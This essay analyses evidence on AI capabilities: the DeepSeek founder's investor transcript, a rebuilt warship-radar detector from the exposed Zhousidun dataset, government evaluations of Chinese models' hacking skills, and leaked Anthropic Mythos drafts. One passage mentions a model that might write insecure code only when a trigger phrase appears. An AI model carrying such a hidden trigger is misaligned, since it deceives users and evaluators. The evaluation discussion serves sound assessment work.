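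Some listeners could also check part of what Liang said. Tencent runs large data centres and would have noticed a false claim about which chips Chinese companies could buy. ChainCatcher reports that DeepSeek preferred investors with no stake in other developers of large models, but that hardly any leading fund could meet that condition. Funds with such stakes could compare Liang's account with what his rivals had told them. None of the investors could easily count DeepSeek's own chips, so they knew little more about those than the public did.

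A founder raising money has good reasons to overstate a shortage of chips. Doing so gives the investors' money an obvious use, makes a technical lag look like something money can fix, and makes the company's past results look more impressive. Liang presents the lag this way when he says that the only gap with the United States is resources, and that differences in models, applications and even staff come down to computing power.

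His later answers don't fully support this. When asked about post-training, he said the gap was mainly in high-quality labelled data. Chinese companies had started working on this seriously only about half a year earlier, and in his view neither money nor chips would speed it up much. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. This was awkward to tell people investing billions in a research company, so it is probably more reliable than the simpler claim that everything depends on chips.

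Liang also has a reason to understate the shortage, because investors have little use for a company that can't spend their money. Yet he openly says that spending the whole sum on chips within six months would be ideal but unrealistic, and that his purchasing team would be doing extremely well to spend 20 billion yuan this year. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that training on Chinese chips drew more questions than any other topic, which suggests that the investors were worried about supply. Liang makes his most hopeful claim about that same worry, predicting that within a year everyone will see that software for Chinese chips is no longer an obstacle.

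So the shortage is credible, but the claim that it explains the whole gap is less so. The forecast about Chinese chips deserves the most caution, because it was what the investors most wanted to hear and nobody could test it in May.

One admission went against his interests more clearly. Liang said that large internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can buy some chips that ChinaTalk's translation calls "noncompliant." He presumably meant Nvidia chips that American export rules bar from sale to China. The remark reassured the investors about supply but risked sanctions if it got out. That makes it more believable than an ordinary boast, provided that the software transcribed the word for "noncompliant" correctly.

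### Chips in hand and chips on order

Liang gives DeepSeek's total computing power as about 20,000 "H equivalents", most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Several Nvidia chips have names starting with H, and their speeds differ. The H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, does arithmetic at about a seventh of the speed of the H100. "Equivalent" suggests that he had converted everything into one unit, probably the H100 or the similar H800, but this is not clear from the transcript.

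The figure is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had access to around 50,000 H-generation Nvidia chips. Many of these were thought to be weaker models, so together they might amount to little more than 20,000 equivalents. But then most of them would have been in place for over a year, and Liang says that most had only just arrived. Either the estimate was too high, the hedge fund kept many of the chips, or Liang was counting only part of what DeepSeek could use, and the transcript alone doesn't show which.

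The most quoted number is 16,000 Ascend 950 cards from Huawei. Liang first describes it as production capacity that Huawei has set aside for DeepSeek, compared with well over 100,000 cards for a big internet company. Later he says that Huawei is giving DeepSeek 16,000 cards. In another answer he says that systems built from the 950 will ship in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. In May, then, the figure was mostly cards on order, not machines running in a data centre. It certainly wasn't the number of chips that had trained V4, which DeepSeek had released as a preview on 24 April.

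Liang says the 16,000 cards are equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips, the generation after H. Elsewhere he says that four 950s match one GB300, an advanced Blackwell chip. Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio by comparing the GB300 with the 950DT, a version of Huawei's chip due late in 2026. His results depend heavily on what the chips are doing.

| Basis of comparison | Huawei cards per GB300 | What 16,000 cards are worth in GB300s |
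|---|---|---|
| Liang's ratio | 4 | 4,000 |
| Memory | about 2 | about 8,000 |
| Running a finished model for users | 2.9–3.3 | 4,800–5,500 |
| Raw arithmetic | about 5 | about 3,200 |
| Training a frontier model | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

Running a model depends largely on how fast a chip can move data through its memory, where Huawei is relatively strong. Training needs more raw arithmetic, and thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so slow connections and breakdowns matter more. Liang applied his ratio of four to training as well, where it probably overstates Huawei's performance by a factor of two or more. These are engineering estimates for a chip that was not yet widely available, and real systems could perform better or worse.

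Liang makes that comparison when he discusses the largest American model. He believes it activates about 800 billion parameters per token, while the largest Chinese models activate tens of billions. To train a model of that size, he says, DeepSeek would need 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s, plus more chips for the research beforehand.

The formula from the GPT-4 leak allows a rough check of Liang's estimate of the number of chips needed. A run with 800 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens, the token count Cunningham assumes for another large Chinese model, would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scaling up Cunningham's training times gives about five weeks on 50,000 GB300s and about twelve weeks on 200,000 Huawei cards. Both times are practical, so Liang's estimate is reasonable, even though the two clusters are far from equal in speed.

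The 800 billion figure is much weaker evidence, because Liang's authority on DeepSeek's chips doesn't extend to another company's secrets. American laboratories don't publish such figures for their best models, and he may have heard it from someone, read it, or worked it out from prices and speeds.

His statement about Chinese models was easier to check, and it soon went out of date. LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, fits the statement, with an average of about 48 billion active parameters. But about ten weeks after the meeting, Cunningham wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 activates 104 billion.

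LongCat is also relevant to the forecast that Chinese chips will soon be good enough. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without having to go back to an earlier saved copy. Cunningham finds this account technically feasible and consistent, but nobody outside the company can verify it. He estimates that the final run took about 33 days; Meituan has not published the duration or how efficiently the chips worked. He also places LongCat well below the leading models. If Meituan's account is true, Liang was right that software no longer prevents large training runs on Chinese chips, at least for a company willing to design its model around the chips' weaknesses.

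### How far behind DeepSeek thought it was

In the transcript, Liang gives several different estimates of the American lead in one short answer. He says that China is 12 months behind, then 12 to 18 months, then 6 to 12. He then sums up the gap as two years with a twentieth of the computing power, and finally as one to two years. He calls this a "narrative" that he wants to change, by cutting the lag to six or even three months while still using only a fraction of American computing power.

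Any one of these figures would be an accurate quotation, but an analyst should record the whole range, from 6 to 24 months, and note that Liang doesn't say what he is measuring. He could mean the best model on each side, the models on sale, or the technology in general. His other answers in the meeting suggest that he distinguished between these, since he expected DeepSeek to come close to a model that was probably Opus but to stay far behind Anthropic's unpublished model.

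DeepSeek's own publications had implied a shorter lag. It claimed that V3 was comparable to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about seven months before V3, in May 2024. The gap may have widened since then because American companies bought far more chips. Or the figures may differ because DeepSeek was promoting a model in its technical report, while a founder explaining to investors why he needs billions of yuan for hardware has no reason to make the lag sound short.

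The transcript is weaker evidence of DeepSeek's capabilities than its open-weight models, which outsiders can test. Liang says these are the same models the company runs for customers. The transcript adds information about the company's plans. Liang hoped to start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters by the end of 2026 at the earliest, and he wanted DeepSeek's next models to help its own researchers before anyone else.

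### Which chips trained V4?

When DeepSeek released the V4 preview, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. A company could do this and still pre-train the model on Nvidia chips, using Huawei's for much of the later training, in which the model mostly generates and scores answers. DeepSeek's statement therefore doesn't show that China can now train leading models without Nvidia, though some readers took it as a sign of this.

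The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, suits this question. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, judging how well that item fits each explanation. An item that fits them all equally doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however striking it is. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, then checks whether the result would change if a key item were false.

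In the table, "mixed" means that both companies' chips did a substantial share of V4's pre-training.

| Evidence | Nvidia only | Mixed | Mainly Huawei | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei chips (April 2026) | fits | fits | fits | no |
| Reuters reported that Huawei chips did some of V4's training | fits, if in later stages | fits | fits | barely |
| Meituan says it trained LongCat on Chinese chips | fits | fits | fits | no |
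| Liang said in May that moving DeepSeek's training software to Huawei chips was unfinished | fits | fits poorly | does not fit | yes |
| Liang said that Huawei's 950 systems would ship late in 2026 | fits | needs older chips | needs older chips | yes |
| A US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia Blackwells | fits | fits | does not fit | yes, if true |

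The April release attracted the most attention, but it doesn't help establish which chips DeepSeek used for training. A company that wants Chinese customers to run its model on Huawei chips will optimise the model for those chips regardless of the hardware it used for training. Cunningham, who recounts the Reuters report, points out that Huawei's own statement didn't specify a stage of training either.

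The most useful remark in the transcript is about software. Liang says that "V3" trained on Nvidia cards but no longer depended on Nvidia's software, because DeepSeek had written its programs in the TileLang language. He says the job would be done once DeepSeek had repeated the process on Huawei cards. The version number may be wrong, since the transcript also mentions a "V3.2 Flash", apparently a mistake for V4 Flash. If he said "V4", the remark is nearly enough to establish that V4 was trained on Nvidia cards. If he meant V3, it is still evidence against V4 having been trained on Huawei cards, because he was describing the move to Huawei's chips as unfinished four weeks after V4 came out.

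DeepSeek could have used an older Huawei chip, the 910C, but Cunningham notes that DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit number format that the 910C does not support directly. DeepSeek has run finished models on that chip by converting them to another format, but running a converted model is easier than training one.

The American official's claim is harder to assess. The US government may have had intelligence on DeepSeek's data centres, but the official did not say where the information came from, and the claim was useful to anyone who wanted stricter export controls. The official made the claim three months before the meeting, so it was at least independent of the transcript.

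Computing power doesn't rule out any of the three. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed per chip DeepSeek achieved when training V3, 10,000 H800s could finish that in a month, so DeepSeek did not need Blackwells. By Cunningham's estimates, 16,000 of the new Huawei cards would take roughly ten weeks, with an uncertainty range of six weeks to seven months. This agrees with Liang's remark that the cards could train DeepSeek's current generation of models but not the next one. However, the cards came too late for V4.

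An analyst can use Bayes' rule to turn the rows that separate the hypotheses into rough probabilities. For example, the analyst might start with 50% for Nvidia only, 35% for mixed and 15% for mainly Huawei. The analyst might then judge that Liang's two statements together have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 under these three hypotheses, and that the official's claim has probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

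| Evidence used | Nvidia only | Mixed | Mainly Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Official's claim only | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| Transcript only | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| Both | 81% | 19% | less than 1% |

The order of likelihood stays the same if either source turns out to be worthless. Pre-training mainly on Huawei chips is very unlikely even without the leak, while the choice between Nvidia chips only and a mix depends more on how far one trusts a garbled transcript. A log of the pre-training run would settle which chips were used.

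### Does the method improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies adopted ACH long before anyone had tested it properly, and the test results have been disappointing. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of giving too much weight to evidence for an explanation one already prefers. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that ACH reduced this bias only in people without experience of intelligence work. Participants mostly agreed on what each item of evidence supported, but were biased in deciding how much each item should count.

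*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in ACH with colleagues from the same intake who used whatever method they liked, on a problem whose correct answer could be calculated. The trained analysts were better at recognising which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts did not follow all the steps of ACH, and that the method might even increase errors.

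Simple arithmetic helped much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%.

For V4, the first table is therefore more trustworthy than the second. Noticing that the April release fits every hypothesis is useful, and trained analysts did well at that kind of sorting. The 81% comes from one set of guesses about how probable each item was. If several people made those guesses independently, their average would probably be better, and the spread between them would show how much of the 81% was personal opinion.

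## The Zhousidun dataset: rebuilding a rival's model from exposed training data

An analyst reading the DeepSeek transcript has to rely on Liang's word and on the software that transcribed it. Exposed training data allows a more direct test, because the analyst can train a model on it and measure how well the model works. In August 2023, researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in California came across a Chinese dataset on Roboflow, a public platform for sharing image datasets and training models on them. The dataset contained 608 labelled images of American and allied warships and was called *Zhousidun*, or "Zeus's Shield", the Chinese nickname for the US Navy's Aegis air and missile defence system. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) describe what they learned by rebuilding a detector from the dataset.

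### What the labels mark

Most of the images show *Arleigh Burke*-class destroyers, the most numerous warships in the US Navy. Only thirteen allied ships are identifiable, although a few dozen from Japan, South Korea and other allies would have been easy to add. On each ship, somebody had drawn boxes around the flat SPY radar panels on the superstructure, which track aircraft and missiles, and around the ship's missile launchers in the deck.

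These labels are unusual because almost all modern methods put a single box around the whole vessel, according to Gupta and colleagues' review of 76 papers on ship detection and similar work. That is enough for civilian users, such as people looking for illegal fishing or sanctions evasion, who have little reason to need the location of a ship's radar. It might matter a great deal to a weapons designer, since a hit on the radar could cripple the ship's defences without sinking it. Another possible use of the labels is more mundane. Detectors tend to confuse destroyers with other vessels, and looking for equipment that only destroyers carry would reduce such mistakes.

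The only clue to who made the dataset is the account name, "shanghaitech-faxfj", which points to ShanghaiTech University. Gupta and colleagues could not tell whether the author was a university researcher trying out new tools, a navy computer scientist on a military project, or an undergraduate hoping to impress defence employers. They think the publication was probably accidental, because the subject was military and the account looked academic. An accident fits the researcher or the navy scientist better than the student, who would have wanted people to see the work.

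The images don't settle the question either. Many have media watermarks, and the satellite views are low-quality screenshots from Google Earth. Three pictures show Chinese destroyers, perhaps because these carry similar-looking radar panels and turned up in the same web search. One person could have done the labelling in only about ten hours, at four boxes an image and 15 seconds a box.

### Training and testing the copy

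Whoever uploaded the dataset had already split it into 557 training images and 51 test images. Gupta and colleagues used the training images to train YOLOv8-large, a free and widely used model that draws boxes around the objects it recognises. They needed only ten Nvidia P100s, a chip from 2016.

Such a detector gives each box a confidence score, and the user sets the minimum score a box needs to be kept. Recall is the share of the real radars and launchers that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Lowering the minimum score usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that figure over the kinds of object. An mAP of 1 would mean that the detector finds everything without a false alarm. In this study, a box counted as correct if its overlap with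 the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered.

The detector reached an mAP of 0.926 on the dataset's own 51 test images, which Gupta and colleagues say many people who work on targeting would consider quite good. But the test images came from the same kind of web search as the training images. The researchers also reported the best score from the whole training run, which can overstate the detector's accuracy when there are so few test images.

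For a harder test, they built a 3D scene of an *Arleigh Burke*-class destroyer in a moderate sea and generated images of it from all around and above, as a small drone or a satellite might see it. They used these images only for testing.

| Test images | mAP | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own test images | 0.926 | not given | not given |
| Synthetic, all angles | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
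| Synthetic, oblique angles | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic, near overhead | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

For every 100 radars and launchers in the synthetic images, the detector found 26 and drew about four false boxes. In views from nearly overhead, it found only 18 and drew one or two false boxes. Gupta and colleagues concluded that a military was unlikely to field such a model, but they called it a great starting point because a small number of real images and better training methods could turn it into a powerful detector.

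The seriousness of a recall of 0.26 depends on the task. Hitting a particular radar panel requires the detector to find that panel, but spotting a destroyer requires it to find only one of the ship's parts. If three parts are visible and the detector misses each independently, it finds at least one 59% of the time (1 − 0.74³). In practice, a bad angle or glare would often make it miss several parts at once, which lowers the chance of spotting the ship in a single picture, but a drone takes many pictures and so has more chances.

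The synthetic test may also have been too hard. Detectors often do worse on computer-generated images simply because those images look different from photographs, so some of the fall from 0.926 to 0.45 may not be due to military conditions. Roboflow had also squeezed every training image into a square, which distorted the ships' shapes. Anyone with the original pictures could avoid this distortion.

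### A minimum for anyone, a maximum for nobody

The rebuilt detector gives a lower bound on the rival's capability, since anyone with these images, free software and a few old chips could do at least as well. It would also be an upper bound only if the rival had no better data, no better model and no more skill at training one.

The condition about data almost certainly does not hold for the Chinese navy. Gupta and colleagues say that the dataset does not represent the navy's sensors or the images it collects. Chinese warships regularly meet American destroyers at sea, once within 150 yards, and can photograph them. Chinese researchers also have access to satellite images that are hard for foreigners to get. The score of 0.34 on images from nearly overhead therefore reflects the quality of Google Earth screenshots more than any limit on Chinese satellites.

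The lower bound hardly depends on the leak, because the pictures were already public. An American analyst could have collected and labelled similar ones and built much the same detector without hearing of Zhousidun. The discovery adds evidence that somebody, probably at a Chinese university, was interested in these parts of these ships. Gupta and colleagues call their analysis of the dataset a potentially useful predictor of China's machine-learning arsenal, which is hard to accept while whoever made the dataset might be an undergraduate. A student could have made the dataset whether or not China's navy had a working detector, so its likelihood ratio as evidence of such a detector is close to 1.

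Data from a rival's own sensors would be much more useful. If someone exposed 50,000 labelled infrared images from a navy's drones, a model trained on them would probably perform much like the navy's own. If none of the images were taken in rain, the navy's model would probably do badly in rain.

### Do states have better models than the public?

Gupta and colleagues chose a public model because they assumed that no state was likely to have a better one. They argued that researchers publish new methods almost at once, so rivals now differ mainly in their data. But even in 2024, their detector was not the best a state could build. They wrote that vision transformers, a newer type of public model, beat models like YOLO by at least 17% on almost all popular tests. They preferred YOLO because it is easier to train and can run on a small drone. A navy that analyses satellite images in a data centre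 doesn't need a model that can run on a drone.

The premise may still be roughly right for narrow tasks such as finding ships in pictures, but it no longer holds for frontier models. In the summer of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. CAISI had also tested versions of the American models that the public cannot use, with some safeguards switched off, so at least one government has had access to better models than the public ones.

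Chinese developers can hold back capabilities too. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The company had removed material about hacking from the training data. UA.News' *Moonshot curbed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%. Nobody has independently verified the figures. If they are right, anyone who tests the published weights will underestimate Moonshot's capabilities in hacking, one of the areas that worry foreign governments most.

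Supposing that China has a secret model far ahead of its public ones is a much bigger step. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington fear a hidden advantage that benchmarks miss. Qian thinks such fears often come from mistaking ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Tests of public models can't rule out a secret one. But Chinese developers compete hard for customers, and a company short of chips would lose a lot by keeping its best model off the market for long.

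### Running the rival's own model

When a rival publishes its model's weights, nobody has to rebuild the model from data. Open weights largely solve the problem Scher and Thiergart raise of making sure that the tester has the right model. They also help keep the process secure, because the developer never sees the questions. Testers still face the problem of whether the tests work.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, in the same compressed 8-bit format that Z.ai appears to use for its customers. It followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including the longest reasoning time. It then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, to check that it had installed the model correctly before counting low scores on other tests against the model. For longer tasks, where the model works as an agent, CAISI used standard software and fixed token limits.

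The choice of tests matters as much as the installation. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, it chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them used questions that were not public. V4 looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek had reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. DeepSeek may have picked flattering tests, or its training data may have included public test questions. Some tests are also too easy to reveal much about which model is best. All five models that CAISI compared in its GLM-5.2 report scored at least 95% on each of three mathematics tests.

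To combine the results, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales ability so that a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14 (10^(460/400)), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. This assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything, which is only roughly true. CAISI calculates a separate score for hacking.

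Such tests also take time. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report from June, criticises the US government for having published only three assessments of Chinese models by then, all weeks or months after the models came out. The tests also can't find everything. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. For example, a model might write insecure code only when a request contains a certain phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase would be unlikely to notice.

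### Why a poor set-up makes a model look weak

CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. The prompt asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score, in that order, and contains no mathematics. GLM-5.2 presumably had as much mathematical knowledge without the prompt, but gave more answers that the marking software could not read or that were wrong for some avoidable reason.

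Most mistakes in setting up a test lower the model's score. A model may run out of tokens before it finishes, lack a tool that the task requires, or refuse a question it could have answered, and each of these counts as a failure. Bad prompting very rarely makes a model solve a problem that is beyond it. Scores can be too high for other reasons, such as leaked questions or a task that the model can pass by cheating. If the tester has ruled these out, the score is a lower bound on capability, and a different tester may well get a higher score from the same model. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks its prompts, tools and token limits are the likely reason.

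CAISI's results for a single model can vary too. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, using GLM-5.2 for comparison. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report gives 21%. Chance may explain part of the difference, and a change in the set-up may explain the rest.

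The same assessment shows how an average can hide a capability. The two institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and according to TechInformed, Moonshot has since published the weights, so anyone with enough chips can keep trying. If the true success rate is one in ten, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, which could plausibly be anything from under 1% to over 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the result is a lower bound for attacks on weakly protected systems and much weaker evidence about well-defended ones.

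UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, could run only some of their tests, and based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They also limited each attempt on the network to 100 million tokens, and Kimi K3 might have got further with a higher limit.

A model's developer can also improve it after the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and claims that this raised its score on an internal test of long programming tasks from 56% to 61%. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures when the announcement came out, because the weights were not yet available. Anyone with Kimi K3's weights can train it further in the same way, given enough chips and skill. The July scores are therefore a minimum for what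 Moonshot and everyone else who has downloaded the model can get from it.

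## The leaked drafts about Claude Mythos, checked against the released model

Outside tests can also show how accurate a leak was, if the model it describes comes out soon afterwards. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system exposed nearly 3,000 internal files to the public, as Fortune first reported. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the files included drafts of a blog post about an unreleased model. Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, eleven days after the drafts became public, and by June outsiders had published enough to check most of the drafts' claims.

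The exposure was apparently an accident, so no leaker had selected the files, and grading the source's reliability would mean little. Anthropic's staff had written the drafts for publication, so it hardly matters here whether the company, which was preparing to sell shares, staged the exposure for publicity.

### Two versions of one announcement

The drafts came in two versions that differ only in the model's name, which is Mythos in version 1 and Capybara in version 2. Somebody changed the name in version 2's title and body but missed the subtitle, which still says that Anthropic has finished training "Claude Mythos". Both versions explain the name as evoking "the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas", which is a plausible reason to choose Mythos but an odd one to choose Capybara. An analyst could have worked out from these details, even without version numbers,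 that the Capybara text was an edited copy of the Mythos text.

The two versions therefore count as one source, and their agreement about the model's abilities does not corroborate either one. The later version also used a name that Anthropic dropped when it went back to Mythos. Anthropic told Fortune that these were "early drafts of content that were being considered for publication".

Anthropic confirmed less than the drafts claimed. A spokesperson said the company was developing a general-purpose model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity", which it considered a step change and its most capable so far. The spokesperson compared the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones, whereas the drafts put it ahead of everyone else's models too.

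The word "finished" in the subtitle was also less informative than it looked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released at launch, dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at hacking than an early one that outsiders had tested, so "the model" in the drafts could have meant either version.

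### What a careful reader would have believed on 27 March

A foreign analyst who had only these drafts on 27 March could have drawn five claims about the model from them. According to the drafts, it belonged to a new class above Opus, until then Anthropic's largest line. It had "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It was very expensive to run and would be very expensive to use. Anthropic would release it slowly, starting with a small group of customers who would evaluate it for security work.

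The claim that the model was expensive was the most believable, because a company gains little by telling customers that its product costs a lot. The slow release was believable as a plan, since Anthropic could carry it out whatever the model was like, but for the same reason it was poor evidence of capability. The new class was partly a marketing decision, since any company can put a new label on a model, though the drafts also called this one "larger", which was consistent with the high cost.

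Anthropic had reason to be careful about the scores because customers would soon run their own tests. But a rival's analyst could not work out the size of the improvement from the word "dramatically". The comparison was also with Anthropic's previous model, and the analyst would care more about a comparison with the best model on the market.

The claimed lead in cyber capabilities called for the most skepticism. Anthropic could not have tested its competitors' unreleased models, so the claim covered at most the models it could access. OpenAI had already finished pre-training an unreleased model, code-named Spud, according to The Decoder's report on the leak. The drafts also warned of an "upcoming wave" of models that would exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Such a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful.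 It also weakened the claim of a lead, since any lead would be short if such a wave was coming.

*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat all such announcements as advertising aimed at customers and investors. That is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't help an analyst decide how much to discount the claims in them.

### The scores, and the choice of comparison

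The table gives some of Anthropic's own results. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by be7a (2026) copied the other models' scores from the system card, except those on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82.0% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 68.5% |
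| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| CyberGym (cybersecurity) | 83% | 67% | not given | not given |

The drafts' phrase "dramatically higher" is fair for coding, proofs and cybersecurity when Mythos Preview is compared with Opus 4.6, but only for coding when it is compared with the best competitor. The 55-point rise in mathematics was almost entirely Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2%. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) found that Mythos Preview led the best listed competitor in 17 of 18 published comparisons, by a median of 13.1 points in those 17. All of these figures came from Anthropic.

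Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is one of its most quoted results and one of the least trustworthy. *How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter essay from May, reports that an OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 82 of the problems, many with tests that reject correct answers. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed about 51 of the faulty ones, which suggests that it had seen some of the answers in training. Anthropic examined this and concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement, although it used an AI judge to estimate which answers the model had memorised. SWE-bench Pro is a better test, but the essay raises a similar doubt about it.

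### How long the cyber lead lasted

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was the first independent check. It included the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI later gave to Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

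So on the day of its release the model was ahead of everything AISI had tested, but it is less clear whether it was far ahead. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had three successes between them, a given model would have all three about 11% of the time. Mythos Preview also failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial site, and neither simulation had active defenders.

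Anthropic's Firefox test shows a bigger gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Given known flaws in an old version of the browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, but it still did better than the earlier models when Anthropic removed them. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

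By 7 May, when Axios published *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), testing had suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the former Spud, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's results on the expert puzzles as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, within the margin of error. AISI's April figure for Mythos Preview was 73%, so a difference of a few points means little. On these puzzles, Anthropic's lead lasted at most a month from the April announcement, or about ten weeks from its first internal use of the model. The ten-week figure is probably too high, since OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it.

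In mid-May, Mythos Preview seemed to regain its lead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither difference is conclusive alone. If the two models were equally good at the company network, their nine successes there would favour Mythos Preview at least this much about 18% of the time.

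Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains the confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a considerably better version in April. Some popular tests were also too easy to separate the models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and put the April version about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. *How good is Mythos?* had put Mythos Preview less than one month ahead, but Epoch AI's estimate is better because the earlier one was written before AISI's second report and relied heavily on CyberGym, which Epoch AI considers nearly saturated.

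The model's lead is mainly in turning known flaws into working attacks. The evidence for a lead in finding unknown flaws, a separate skill, is weaker. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use to find them, and older models with the same budget might also have found many of them. In the heavily audited software library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The drafts' phrase "cyber capabilities" covered both skills, so the claim was largely right about exploiting known flaws but doubtful about finding new ones.

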